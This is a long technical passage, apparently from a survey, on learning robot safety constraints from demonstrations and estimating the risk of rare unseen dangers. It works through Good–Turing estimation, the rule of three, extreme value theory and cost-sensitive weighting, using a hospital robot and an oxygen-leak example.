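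Later work keeps the comparison with a reward-seeking agent. In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) treat the agent's high-reward runs as a mixture of permissible and forbidden behaviour, and reuse samples from earlier rounds so that the network retains the constraints it has learned. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) also describes a constraint as whatever best separates the states the agent visits from those the expert visits.

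A more substantial change is to let the user set a required level of confidence. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. The program estimates what share of people would judge each run safe and how uncertain that estimate is, then uses a value from the low end of the range. When demonstrations are few, the range is wide and the constraint is strict. If the robot then earns too little reward, the user knows to collect more demonstrations, which allow a looser constraint.

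Here a lack of data leads to more caution, whereas Scobee and Sastry's program forbids nothing until the data justify it. Caution is a better default for a hospital, but the confidence level doesn't protect against every rare danger. In their experiments, Subramanian and colleagues check the confidence level by measuring the share of runs that break the true constraint. At 70 percent confidence, fewer than 30 percent of runs should break it. A robot that drove into every oxygen leak would break the constraint on only 0.02 percent of runs, so it would pass this check even at 99 percent confidence. The check on the number of demonstrations wouldn't catch the problem either, because it tests for too little reward, and ignoring leaks doesn't reduce the robot's reward.

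### Several constraints can fit the same runs

Even with plenty of data, demonstrations may not determine which constraint the expert obeyed. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, measured this ambiguity on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped unsafe region. Each cell could be safe or unsafe, so there were 2^25 (about 34 million) possible unsafe sets. A safe demonstration rules out every set that includes a cell it crosses. After four demonstrations, eight cells remained unvisited, which left 2^8 (256) possible sets.

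They then used the routes the expert had passed up. If another route to the same goal scores better on the expert's objective, and the expert is choosing well, that route must contain at least one unsafe cell. Listing the better-scoring routes cut the possibilities to three: one of two cells was unsafe, the other was, or both were. No further demonstration could settle this, because no better-scoring route passed through just one of them.

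This reasoning doesn't depend on how often a pattern appears, so one detour can be enough. If staff turned back at an oxygen alarm just once, and going on would have been quicker, something about going on must have been forbidden. The program could find the rule if the alarm were one of its features, but if it recorded only the robot's position, it would find a contradiction, because robots cross the same room safely on other days.

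The weakness of this approach is that it assumes demonstrators leave the most efficient route only for safety. A porter who turned back to chat with a colleague would generate a false constraint as easily as one who turned back because of a leak would generate a true one. Chou and colleagues therefore relax this assumption for human drivers. They treat a route as certainly unsafe only if its cost is less than 90 percent of the cost of the driver's own route, and assign a probability to routes between 90 and 100 percent. This tolerates small inefficiencies, but it can miss a danger that the driver avoided by taking a slightly less efficient route.

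Chou and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for any number of demonstrations. If a robot can move at most a certain distance per step, the program can identify with certainty only an outer shell of the unsafe region, no thicker than that distance. Any route to the interior crosses the shell first, so the shell alone could explain why the expert stayed away.

Asking for particular demonstrations can help with this kind of doubt. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a program that picks start and goal positions for new demonstrations to reduce uncertainty about the constraint. The program could prompt the hospital's staff to guide a robot past an unexplored corner, but choosing a start and a goal wouldn't cause an oxygen leak.

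A stricter standard is to recover the true constraint exactly. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which only one constraint fits, apart from its scale. There must be as many distinct expert behaviours as there are combinations of state and action, none of them a mixture of the others, and the constraint must reduce every expert's reward. On a grid of 25 cells with eight moves, that means 200 different experts. Recording whether there is a leak would double the number of states and raise the requirement to 400.

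Kim and colleagues regard exact recovery as "a red herring on realistic problems". They recommend demonstrations of many tasks that share a constraint. In a simulated maze, a network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks, while a network trained on all ten roughly recovered the real walls.

### Constraints that a robot has no reason to break

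The best defence of these methods is that failing to learn a constraint does no harm if the robot has no incentive to break it. Kim and colleagues argue that if a learner will only want to visit some states, designers can guarantee its safety without knowing the constraint everywhere. Scobee and Sastry's remark about the missed obstacle cells relies on the same reasoning. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the idea formally in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. To explain an expert's behaviour, a learned cost needs to penalize only actions that the expert never takes and that would earn more reward than the expert earns.

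In the basement example, this defence largely works. The unconstrained agent uses the basement on 4.7 percent of runs because the model assumes the agent chooses imperfectly. A robot that always took the best permitted route would never go there, so the missing rule would make no difference. But if the robot chose as randomly as the model assumes, it would use the basement about once every 21 runs.

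The defence weakens if the hospital gives the robot a new task. If the goal in Scobee and Sastry's grid moved to the top left corner, the diagonal move that their program never forbade could become part of the best route. Yue and colleagues prove that a strict learned constraint protects a robot in a new setting wherever breaking it would raise the robot's reward in both the old setting and the new one. The proof doesn't cover places where breaking it would raise the reward only in the new setting.

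The share *p* is the probability that the condition arises multiplied by the probability that the robot then breaks the rule, so either can make it small. The robot can always make the diagonal move but has no reason to. The oxygen leak is a bigger problem. Leaks are rare, but a robot without a leak rule will drive through the room almost every time because that is the shortest route. If it does so in 90 percent of leaks, the hospital still bears 90 percent of the leak's expected loss, or 180 units per run. A low *p* is therefore reassuring only when the robot's own preferences keep it low.

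Kim and colleagues also offer a statistical guarantee. If the program is given enough tasks drawn at random from the same source, a robot that obeys the learned constraint will be nearly as safe as the expert, but only on average over tasks from that source. The number of tasks their formula requires grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Suppose each task has a single step, one task in 5,000 involves a leak, and ignoring a leak counts as a violation of size 1. A robot that ignored every leak would add only 0.0002 to the average. To reduce the error to that level, the formula requires about 25 million tasks, leaving aside constants and a logarithmic factor, though fewer might be enough. But the model also caps the violation in any single step at 1, so a fire can't count for more than a broken vial if both are already at the maximum.

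### Learning the point of no return

Even with enough data and the right incentives, the hospital may misunderstand what its program has learned. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that these methods generally recover the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the set of states in which something has already gone wrong. For a car heading towards a tree, the failure is the collision, but the tube also includes every combination of position and speed at which it is too late to brake or swerve.

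Part of the proof is that an expert who never hits the tree also never enters a state from which hitting it is inevitable. Avoiding the tree and avoiding the whole tube therefore lead to the same behaviour, so safe demonstrations can't show which the expert had in mind. The rest of the proof compares how often the unconstrained agent and the expert visit each state. The learned constraint forbids the states that the agent visits and the expert never does. It exactly matches the tube if the expert visits every safe state at least occasionally, which Qadri and colleagues acknowledge is hard to guarantee in practice. Demonstrations of many tasks make this assumption more plausible.

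Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car steering round a circular obstacle. They used about 200 demonstrations for each of two versions of the car, one that could turn and change speed quickly and one that was sluggish. The constraint learned for the agile car was close to the obstacle itself, and the one for the sluggish car was larger. Both resembled the tubes that a numerical solver computed from the cars' equations of motion. They attribute the remaining errors to places that the experts seldom visited.

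Some rare conditions change the size of the tube by changing how the system moves. Suppose a robot travelling at 2 metres per second needs half a metre to stop on a dry floor and 2 metres on a wet one. On dry days, the staff often let it come within 1 metre of a bed at full speed before braking. On a wet floor, they slow down much earlier. If the log records only position and speed, "1 metre from a bed at full speed" appears many times in successful demonstrations, so the program can't forbid it, even though a collision is inevitable from that state on a wet floor. The staff's caution on the 2 percent of runs with a wet floor doesn't change the learned constraint, because the state appears safe in the other 98 percent.

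Recording whether the floor is wet would fix this in principle, since the program could then learn a separate constraint for wet floors. But it would have to learn it from about 200 runs, which might not include every corner and speed that matters.

A good model of how the robot moves could also supply what is missing. Qadri and colleagues analyse the transfer of a learned constraint to a system that moves differently. A constraint from an agile system works well on a less agile one, because it roughly marks the failure itself and the new system can calculate how early to brake. A constraint from a sluggish system makes an agile one too cautious. To recover the failure itself, they suggest learning constraints from several systems that move differently and forbidding only the states that every one of those constraints forbids.

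This analysis assumes that the robot plans with the correct equations of motion for its current situation. A robot that knew the floor was wet, and knew its stopping distance on wet floors, could keep a safe distance using a constraint learned on dry ones, but a robot that assumed the floor was dry would start braking half a metre from the bed and hit it. An oxygen leak is harder to handle because it changes what counts as a failure rather than how the robot moves. A spark that is normally harmless can start a fire, and the robot couldn't derive a rule against sparks from better equations of motion.

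## What no estimator can learn about conditions never seen

About one hospital in seven would have no oxygen leak in its log of 10,000 runs. A lower threshold or a better scoring rule wouldn't help that hospital, because its log holds no evidence about leaks. It could still ask how likely the next run is to include something that isn't in the log.

### Estimating the unseen share

Suppose staff file each run under a heading for the most unusual thing that happened on it, such as "wet floor" or "lift out of order". The missing mass is the total probability of the headings that haven't come up yet. Simple counting can't estimate it, because every missing heading has a count of zero.

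The Good–Turing estimator uses the number of headings that came up exactly once to estimate the chance that the next run will have a new heading. If 30 headings each appear on a single run out of 10,000, the estimate is 30/10,000, or 0.3 percent, so about 1 run in 333 should have a new heading. This works because each logged run can be tested as if it were the next one, by removing it and checking whether its heading appears among the other 9,999. For 30 of the runs, it doesn't. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) note in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that the estimate is exactly right on average for a log one run shorter.

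The estimate is only a total, so it doesn't show what the new conditions will be or how much harm they'll do. If the 0.3 percent is all burst balloons and lost shoes that cause a loss of 1 unit each, the expected loss is 0.003 units per run. If a fifteenth of it is oxygen leaks, the expected loss is 200 units per run. The log could contain the same 30 headings in either case.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to conditions that appear fewer than a chosen number of times, and add a version that weights each condition by its risk, using weights the user supplies. In an illustration with data from wrist sensors, they give walking a weight of 0.2 and a fall a weight of 1. But their calculation takes each condition's share of the data as its probability, so a condition with no records adds nothing, whatever its weight.

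The result also depends on how finely the user divides the conditions. Pal and colleagues started with 14 activities in a public dataset of people wearing motion sensors, then split them by sensor tilt into 44 types, and split those by movement intensity into 78. The estimated share of thinly covered conditions rose with each split. If a hospital classified its runs by floor, minute, load and battery level, every run might be unique, which would make the Good–Turing estimate 100 percent.

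Counting similar runs together, instead of identical ones, avoids some of this. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) studies an estimator of the chance that a new record will resemble one that appeared a given number of times, and proves limits on its error for any definition of similarity. For records seen once in a log of 10,000, those limits put the typical error in the worst case between 0.3 and 6 percentage points. An oxygen leak has a probability of 0.02 percent, so even an error of 0.3 points would hide it.

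All these estimates assume that future runs will come from the same source as the logged ones. If porters steer round the storeroom on every run, the 0.3 percent is the chance that a porter will meet something new. A robot that takes the short route through the storeroom has a different chance of meeting something new, which we can't estimate from the log.

### A limit on every estimator

The Good–Turing estimate improves steadily in absolute terms with more data. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of records. But the missing mass also shrinks as the log grows, so a small absolute error can still be a large relative one. An estimate of 0.03 percent is only 0.02 percentage points above a true value of 0.01 percent, but it is three times the true value. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn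 scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) therefore treats relative error as the more reasonable measure. Relative error is also what matters to the hospital, because a threefold error in a probability produces a threefold error in the expected loss.

Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator can achieve a small relative error for every distribution. For any formula the hospital uses, there is some set of conditions and probabilities for which the relative error has at least a fixed probability of exceeding a fixed level, however many times the log doubles in length.

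Their proof starts from a list of conditions, each half as common as the one before. They split every entry after the first into two variants, one three times as probable as the other, and leave open which is which. Suppose one entry is an oxygen leak, which can come from the left valve or the right valve. The log contains every condition from the earlier entries and a left-valve leak, but no right-valve leak and nothing from the later entries. Because each entry is half as common as the last, all the later entries together are as probable as an oxygen leak. The missing mass is therefore 1.75 times the probability of an oxygen leak if the right valve is more likely to leak than the left, and 1.25 times if it is less likely.

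The log is identical in both cases, so any formula gives the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong by at least a sixth in one of them. A longer log would eventually show which valve leaks more, but the same doubt would then arise about a rarer pair.

The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it does not show that estimates are usually bad. The proof shows only that such an ambiguous log occurs with a probability of at least 0.02 percent, and Mossel and Ohannessian say they did not seriously try to find the best figures.

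The Good–Turing estimator is unreliable when each condition in a list is half as common as the one before. A log will then contain, on average, about 1.4 conditions that appear exactly once, whether it covers a thousand runs or a billion. An estimate based on so few examples varies widely from log to log, and it is zero when no condition appears exactly once.

The estimator works much better when rare conditions are so numerous that the number seen exactly once keeps growing as the log gets longer. Such distributions have heavy tails, as word frequencies in a language do. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, 2018) gives a simpler proof of the impossibility theorem and shows that Good–Turing is close to the best possible method for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. The error can still shrink slowly. If the probability of the kth most common condition is roughly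 proportional to 1/k², halving the relative error takes about 16 times as much data.

Estimation is also possible if the hospital knows the mathematical form of the distribution. For example, if each condition is a fixed fraction as common as the one before, the hospital can estimate that fraction from the common conditions and calculate the rest. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that this works. But the estimate is reliable only if the assumed form is correct, and data on common conditions can't show whether the pattern continues among the rare ones.

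*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) extends the impossibility from the total probability of unseen types to that of types seen any fixed number of times, such as twice. The hospital with two leaks in its log therefore has no universal guarantee about the combined probability of everything it has seen twice.

### What unvisited states cost an imitator

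A robot that copies the staff needs to know what to do, though it doesn't need to estimate any probabilities. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) calculate how much reward such a robot can lose because of gaps in its demonstrations. Each run has *H* steps, and at each step the robot is in one of *S* states and can earn a reward of up to 1. With *N* demonstrations, the robot's average shortfall from the expert's total reward is, in the worst case, proportional to *S* × *H*²/*N*.

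If the expert always acts the same way in a given state at a given step, behaviour cloning's loss halves when the number of demonstrations doubles and quadruples when runs are twice as long. No other learner can do better by more than a constant factor. The loss grows with the square of the number of steps because a longer run gives the robot more chances to meet an unfamiliar state and more points to lose after a mistake.

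Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no learner can do better by constructing an environment with one common state, many rare ones, and a bad state that gives no reward and has no exit. In every state except the bad one, the expert's action earns 1 point, and the next state is random. Any other action sends the robot to the bad state. The robot can copy the expert wherever a demonstration visited the same state at the same step, but elsewhere it has to guess.

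Each rare state has a probability of 1/(*N* + 1) at every step, so it has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from all *N* demonstrations at a given step. Much rarer states would hardly ever come up, and much more common ones would almost certainly appear in the demonstrations. With 10,000 demonstrations, 50 steps and 100 rare states, a robot that avoided the bad state would meet an unvisited state on about 17 percent of its runs. If it always guessed wrong, it would lose 4.4 of its 50 points on average.

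Like the guarantee from Kim and colleagues, this bound leaves out the harm from a fire, because the model caps each run's loss at *H* points. For the hospital, the corresponding figure is the leak's expected loss multiplied by the chance that the log contains no leak, which is 200 × 13.5 percent, or 27 units per run. It grows in proportion to the damage a fire would cause, and nothing in the log limits that damage.

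Rajaraman and colleagues prove that questioning the expert with a method called DAgger doesn't improve the worst case. In DAgger, the learner acts for itself while the expert supplies the right action for each state it reaches. In the environment they use for the proof, a robot that departs from the expert's action goes straight to the bad state, where it learns nothing useful for the rest of the run. It can do no better than follow the expert throughout, which produces the same data as ordinary demonstrations. The proof covers only questions about states the robot visits, so the hospital could still ask its staff about a leak that hasn't happened.

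Knowing exactly how each action changes the state helps, because a robot can then plan a route back to familiar states after a mistake. Rajaraman and colleagues give a method that uses this knowledge and whose loss grows with *H* to the power 1.5 instead of *H*². For a run of 50 steps, this makes the loss about seven times smaller, ignoring constants. Even with this knowledge, every learner's worst-case loss is at least proportional to *S* × *H*/*N*.

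### What a clean record rules out

If a log of *n* independent runs shows no leaks, an analyst can still be 95 percent confident that the leak rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is about 5 percent. *Missing data as data* attributes this rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

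After 10,000 runs without a leak, the upper limit on the leak rate is 3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3,333. The true rate of 1 in 5,000 is below this limit, so these runs don't rule it out. Ruling it out would take about 15,000 runs without a leak. At the upper limit, leaks would cost the hospital an average of 300 units per run, 150 times the cost of wet floors.

The same limit applies to every danger absent from the log, so the rule can't rank unseen dangers, and an escaped tiger can look as likely as a burst water main. A danger may also have been present without anyone recording it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects in a trial before interpreting a count of zero. If the hospital's sensors catch only half of all leaks, 10,000 clean runs count as only 5,000, and the limit rises to 1 in 1,667.

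Treating a zero count as proof of absence can be badly wrong when the thing being counted is rare. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* describes a search for RNA features that occur in liver tumours but not in normal tissue. Applying the rule of three cut the number of candidates with well-supported absence from normal samples from 981 to 8. Most of the others were so rare that the normal samples would probably have missed them anyway.

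The rule is cautious partly because of its starting assumptions. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst states in advance how plausible each possible rate is, then updates this with the data. If all rates are equally plausible at first, 10,000 clean runs leave a 13.5 percent chance that the leak rate exceeds 1 in 5,000. A common alternative, Jeffreys' prior, gives more initial weight to rates near zero and lowers that chance to 4.6 percent, which is enough to rule out rates above 1 in 5,000 with 95 percent confidence. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, recommend treating all rates as equally plausible until there is an accepted way to include other knowledge.

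An international safety standard for cars gives a general formula for planning tests. If *A* is the highest acceptable rate and α is the acceptable chance of passing a system that exceeds it, the test must run for −ln(α)/*A* without an incident. That is about 3/*A* for 95 percent confidence and 4.6/*A* for 99 percent.

Suppose the hospital wants fires from leaks to cost it no more on average than wet floors do, which is 2 units per run. At 1,000,000 units per fire, the acceptable rate is 1 in 500,000 runs, and the test requires 1.5 million runs without a fire, which would take 41 years at 100 runs a day. For a car with an acceptable rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the test requires 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A large driverless fleet can eventually cover that distance, but a prototype can't.

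Betschinske and colleagues explain that a system fails the test if an incident occurs during it, and that extending the test would give an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck. If engineers change the software, they need a new test, because even a small change can alter the system's behaviour considerably.

Splitting the problem in two can make the test much shorter. Betschinske and colleagues describe estimating how often a triggering condition occurs, and then how often the system fails when it does. If the hospital has thought of leaks and knows that they occur on 1 run in 5,000, its robots can meet the target by mishandling no more than 1 leak in 100. Showing this would take about 300 simulated alarms without a mistake, instead of 1.5 million ordinary runs.

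### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory is another way to estimate rates too low to observe directly. It uses the more severe of the ordinary events to predict how often something worse will happen. For example, robots seldom hit beds but often come close, so the near misses can be used to estimate how often a robot will hit one.

Traffic researchers usually measure closeness by time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. For each encounter, the analyst records the smallest value, as *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) does with data from Waymo's driverless cars. The analyst then reverses the sign, so that larger values are worse and a collision is at zero, picks a threshold, keeps only the encounters beyond it, and fits a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution. Under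 this distribution, the chance that one of these encounters exceeds the threshold by more than *y* is (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ). The scale σ sets how quickly encounters become rarer as severity increases, and the shape ξ sets how that rate changes at higher severities.

Suppose the hospital keeps every encounter with a time to collision under 1 second, and σ is 0.2. A collision lies a full second beyond the threshold, so the formula gives these results:

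| Shape ξ | Share of the close encounters that end in a collision |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 58 |
| 0 | 1 in 148 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,024 |
| −0.2 | None |

A negative shape implies a limit on how severe an encounter can be. At −0.2, the limit falls exactly at the point of collision, so the model assigns collisions zero probability. The hospital would have to estimate the shape from encounters without collisions.

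Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested this kind of extrapolation against real crashes. They simulated the morning rush hour five times at each of five junctions in Leeds, using a driving model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They then fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the simulated near misses and compared its predictions with police records for 2021 to 2023.

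When they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the predictions, the averages for all five junctions fell within the 95 percent confidence intervals for the real crash rates. This is encouraging, but the intervals were wide. At a junction with one crash a year, any prediction from 0.21 to 2.92 counted as correct. The average error was 0.61 crashes a year, compared with 1.13 for predicting no crashes anywhere.

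When the five hours were combined into one larger sample, only three of the five predictions fell within their intervals, even though a larger sample should have made the fit more reliable. At one junction, the fitted curve ended 0.23 seconds short of a collision, so it predicted no crashes, but the police had recorded two in three years. The separate fits for that junction had given shape parameters from −0.42 to −0.04, a wider range than the table above covers.

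Liu, Prato and Markkula also tried a standard traffic simulator in which vehicles follow fixed rules. With its default settings, the fitted shape parameter at four junctions was below −1, a range in which the statistical theory no longer gives valid estimates, and the prediction for the fifth junction was zero. The simulated near misses came in clumps instead of thinning out smoothly, which probably explains the poor fits.

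The larger problem is that the worst events may differ from near misses in more than severity. The learned driving model produced realistic near misses but highly unrealistic crashes. Counting those crashes directly would have predicted none at three junctions, 1,752 a year at another, and 47,304 a year at a junction that really had fewer than three. Liu, Prato and Markkula suggest that the model's training data contained plenty of close encounters but too few crashes for it to learn how people come to crash.

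Extreme value theory can't avoid this problem with a better formula. Mossel and Ohannessian extend their impossibility theorem to the chance that a new measurement will exceed all earlier ones, and conclude that an analyst must assume some regularity in the tail. Betschinske and colleagues rate the threat to the method's validity as ranging from slight to serious. Even a good estimate is only a rate, and *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) observes that recent studies using sensor data from driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles produce estimates of crash risk, not constraints that a vehicle could obey.

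For the oxygen leak, the hospital would need a different measure, because close passes to beds have nothing to do with fires. It could record the oxygen level in the storeroom, which is normally about 21 percent. Suppose loose fittings sometimes raise it to 21.5 percent, and a generalized Pareto distribution fits those readings well. The hospital could then estimate how often loose fittings will raise it to 22 percent. But if the dangerous leaks come from cracked valves, which raise the level to 30 percent within a minute, the readings from loose fittings contain no information about how often valves crack.

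## Weighting rules by the cost of harm

The hospital's two leaks are too rare to pass most tests of frequency or fit, but leaks account for 99 percent of the expected loss from leaks and wet floors together. An obvious correction is to count harm instead of cases, so that a missed leak matters 10,000 times as much as a missed wet floor. Cost-sensitive learning does this by training or selecting models according to how much harm their errors cause instead of how many errors they make.

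### When a small chance is enough

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the basic rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. This can mean acting on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a very large card payment even if it is probably legitimate.

Suppose a needless stop costs the hospital 10 units and driving through a leak costs 1,000,000. If the probability of a leak is *p*, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 10 and continuing has an expected cost of *p* × 1,000,000. These are equal when *p* is 10/(10 + 1,000,000), so the robot should stop whenever the chance of a leak exceeds about 1 in 100,000. In general, if correct decisions cost nothing, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two error costs. Ling and Sheng (2008) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and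 the Class Imbalance Problem* that ordinary classifiers use a threshold of one half, which treats both errors as equally bad.

Leaks occur on 1 run in 5,000, which is twenty times the threshold of 1 in 100,000, so a robot with no other information should stop on every run. To continue, it needs some sign that a leak is less likely than usual, such as a silent oxygen alarm. The alarm would have to catch at least 95 percent of leaks for its silence to bring the chance down to the threshold.

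Elkan recommends learning probabilities from the unaltered data and applying the costs only when making a decision. He warns that C4.5, a program for building decision trees, often prunes a tree down to a single prediction when all classes but one are rare. Pruned this way, the hospital's tree would predict "no leak" on every run and be right 99.98 percent of the time. Elkan advises against pruning trees that estimate probabilities.

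A threshold as low as 1 in 100,000 also requires very accurate estimates. A robot should stop when the risk is 1 in 50,000 and go on when it is 1 in 200,000, but 10,000 logged runs are too few to distinguish those risks reliably. Ling and Sheng describe a method that only needs the program to rank cases correctly. It then tests cut-offs on examples held back from training and picks the one with the lowest total cost. If the hospital had records of two leaks, it could use one for training and the other for testing.

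### Patterns ranked by value

High-utility pattern mining applies the same idea to rules. *A Survey of Utility-Oriented Pattern Mining* (Gan, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which the user gives each item a value in advance, which can stand for profit, cost or risk. To find the utility of a set of items, the program multiplies each item's value by its quantity and adds up the results over all the records that contain the whole set. It keeps the sets whose utility reaches a minimum. One of the survey's examples is a large transfer to an unauthorized overseas account, which may occur once in several million bank transactions and still matter a great deal.

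Suppose the hospital assigns a value of 1,000,000 to an oxygen alarm, 100 to a wet floor and 0 to everything else. If the alarm appears in two runs and the wet floor in 200, their utilities are 2,000,000 and 20,000. With a minimum utility of 1,000,000, only the alarm passes.

Apriori's shortcut doesn't work for utility, because adding an item to a set can increase the set's utility but never its support. "Backed out" has a utility of 0, so Apriori would drop it on the first pass and never form "oxygen alarm and backed out", which has a utility of 2,000,000.

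The usual replacement is an upper limit called transaction-weighted utility. *A one-phase tree-based algorithm for mining high-utility itemsets from a transaction database* (2019) defines it as the total value of every record that contains the set, including items outside the set. "Backed out" occurs on both leak runs, so its limit is at least 2,000,000 and the program keeps it. Adding items to a set can't increase the number of records that contain it, so it can't raise the limit. The program can therefore safely discard any set whose limit is below the minimum, along with every larger set that contains it. It then calculates exact utilities for the remaining sets. *Discovering Top-k Periodic and High-Utility Patterns* (2025) still prunes with a limit of this kind.

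Mining by utility finds the leak, but it also finds coincidences. "Oxygen alarm and busy lift" also has a utility of 2,000,000 if the lift was busy on both runs, and every other combination that includes the alarm reaches the minimum. Gan and colleagues describe a variant that divides utility by the number of items, so that long sets don't score well just because they're long. This variant still gives the busy lift and backing out the same score.

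Adding up the values of single items also misses dangers that arise only when items are combined. The portable oxygen cylinder and the charging robot would each have a value of 0, so the pair would also have a value of 0.

### What two heavy examples can teach

If the log contains no leaks, the estimated probability of a leak is zero, and multiplying it by 1,000,000 still gives zero. Elkan recommends smoothing, which moves such estimates away from zero. Laplace smoothing replaces *k* cases in *n* runs with (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so 10,000 runs without a leak give an estimate of 1 in 10,002. That is about ten times the threshold for stopping, but any other disaster missing from the log gets the same estimate. The robot would also have to stop on every run until the hospital had logged about 100,000 runs without a leak.

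If the demonstrations include two leaks, those runs can be given more weight. Ling and Sheng note that costs and frequencies are interchangeable, so doubling the cost of a missed leak has the same effect as doubling the proportion of leaks. A weight of 10,000 is therefore like copying each leak run 10,000 times, which adds no new information.

Statisticians measure this loss with Kish's effective sample size, which *weightflow* (2026), a program for weighting surveys, reports as a diagnostic. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If two runs have a weight of 10,000 and the other 9,998 have a weight of 1, it is 29,998² / 200,009,998, or about 4.5. An average over the weighted log is then about as uncertain as an unweighted average over four or five runs.

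| Weight on each leak run | Effective size, 2 leaks in 10,000 runs | Effective size, 200 leaks in 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 3,467 | 346,687 |
| 1,000 | 72 | 7,162 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 450 |
| 100,000 | 2.2 | 220 |

As the weight grows, the effective size falls towards the number of heavily weighted examples, as *MDRefine* (2024), a paper on software for molecular simulations, also notes. The formula is only a rough guide for the hospital. It assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, according to *balance* (2023), another survey-weighting package, but the hospital gives leaks more weight because of their outcome.

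Such a small effective sample leaves the scope of the rule in doubt. Suppose again that both leaks happened at night on the third floor, along with 498 harmless runs. "Stay off the third floor at night" would cause 498 needless stops, weighted at 4,980 units in total, and prevent 2,000,000 units of harm. A rule with 498 false alarms and two successes would look terrible without weights, but the weights make it look almost as good as the rule about the oxygen alarm. Even "stop when the lift is busy", with needless stops weighted at about 50,000 units in total, would look well worth having if the lift was busy during both leaks.

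The program will still choose the alarm rule if the log records the alarm, because that rule causes no needless stops. Otherwise, it will choose whatever combination of coincidental details covers both leaks and the fewest other runs, perhaps "third floor, at night, with a busy lift", and the next leak may well not fit that description.

### Where the costs come from

The figure of 1,000,000 can't come from the log, which records no fire and almost no loss because staff backed out both times. Ling and Sheng say that experts can supply the costs, or a program can learn them in other ways, but that researchers usually take them as given. In *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide for users of the popular programming library scikit-learn, the costs are also given, in a table supplied with the example data on loan applicants.

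Anyone who assigns a cost of 1,000,000 to "oxygen leak" already knows that leaks are dangerous. A cost table, like a list of items to watch for, therefore can't help with a danger that nobody has put in it.

Ling and Sheng mention one fallback for when the costs are unknown, which is to set the cost of missing a rare case in proportion to how outnumbered it is. This would give the leak a weight of 4,999. A burst balloon that appeared on one run would get 9,999, about twice as much.

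### Weights in neural networks

Weights can also lose their effect during training, which matters because several newer constraint learners are neural networks. In a network, a weight multiplies an example's contribution to the error that training reduces. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell 5,000 pictures of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with weights as uneven as 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected predictions early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data, plain networks with very different weights classified about the same share of test pictures as dogs.

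The likely reason is that weights determine which training errors a model accepts, and a large network can classify every training example correctly. Further training tends to move its decision boundary to where the gap between the classes is widest, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a mathematical account of this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

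Byrd and Lipton also removed some of the pictures of one animal and used weights to compensate, but the networks still favoured the animal with more pictures.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, confirm the pattern and explain the early benefit. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, it learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones by step 183. With weights, it had improved on all four by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the last distinction takes √*R* times as long to learn as the first, where *R* is the ratio of common to rare examples. At 5,000 to 1, that is about 71 times as long. With weighting, it takes at most 1.41 times as long, but the trained model is eventually the same with or without weights.

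One remedy is to stop training early, which many people already do without thinking about weights. A language model that Byrd and Lipton tested took more than 100 passes through the data to settle under extreme weights, and the usual number is three or four. Penalizing large parameters also restores some of the weights' effect, but its strength then depends on the size of the penalty as well as on the weights. Byrd and Lipton leave open how to choose a stopping point or a penalty in a principled way, and a hospital with two leaks would have very little data to test its choice on.

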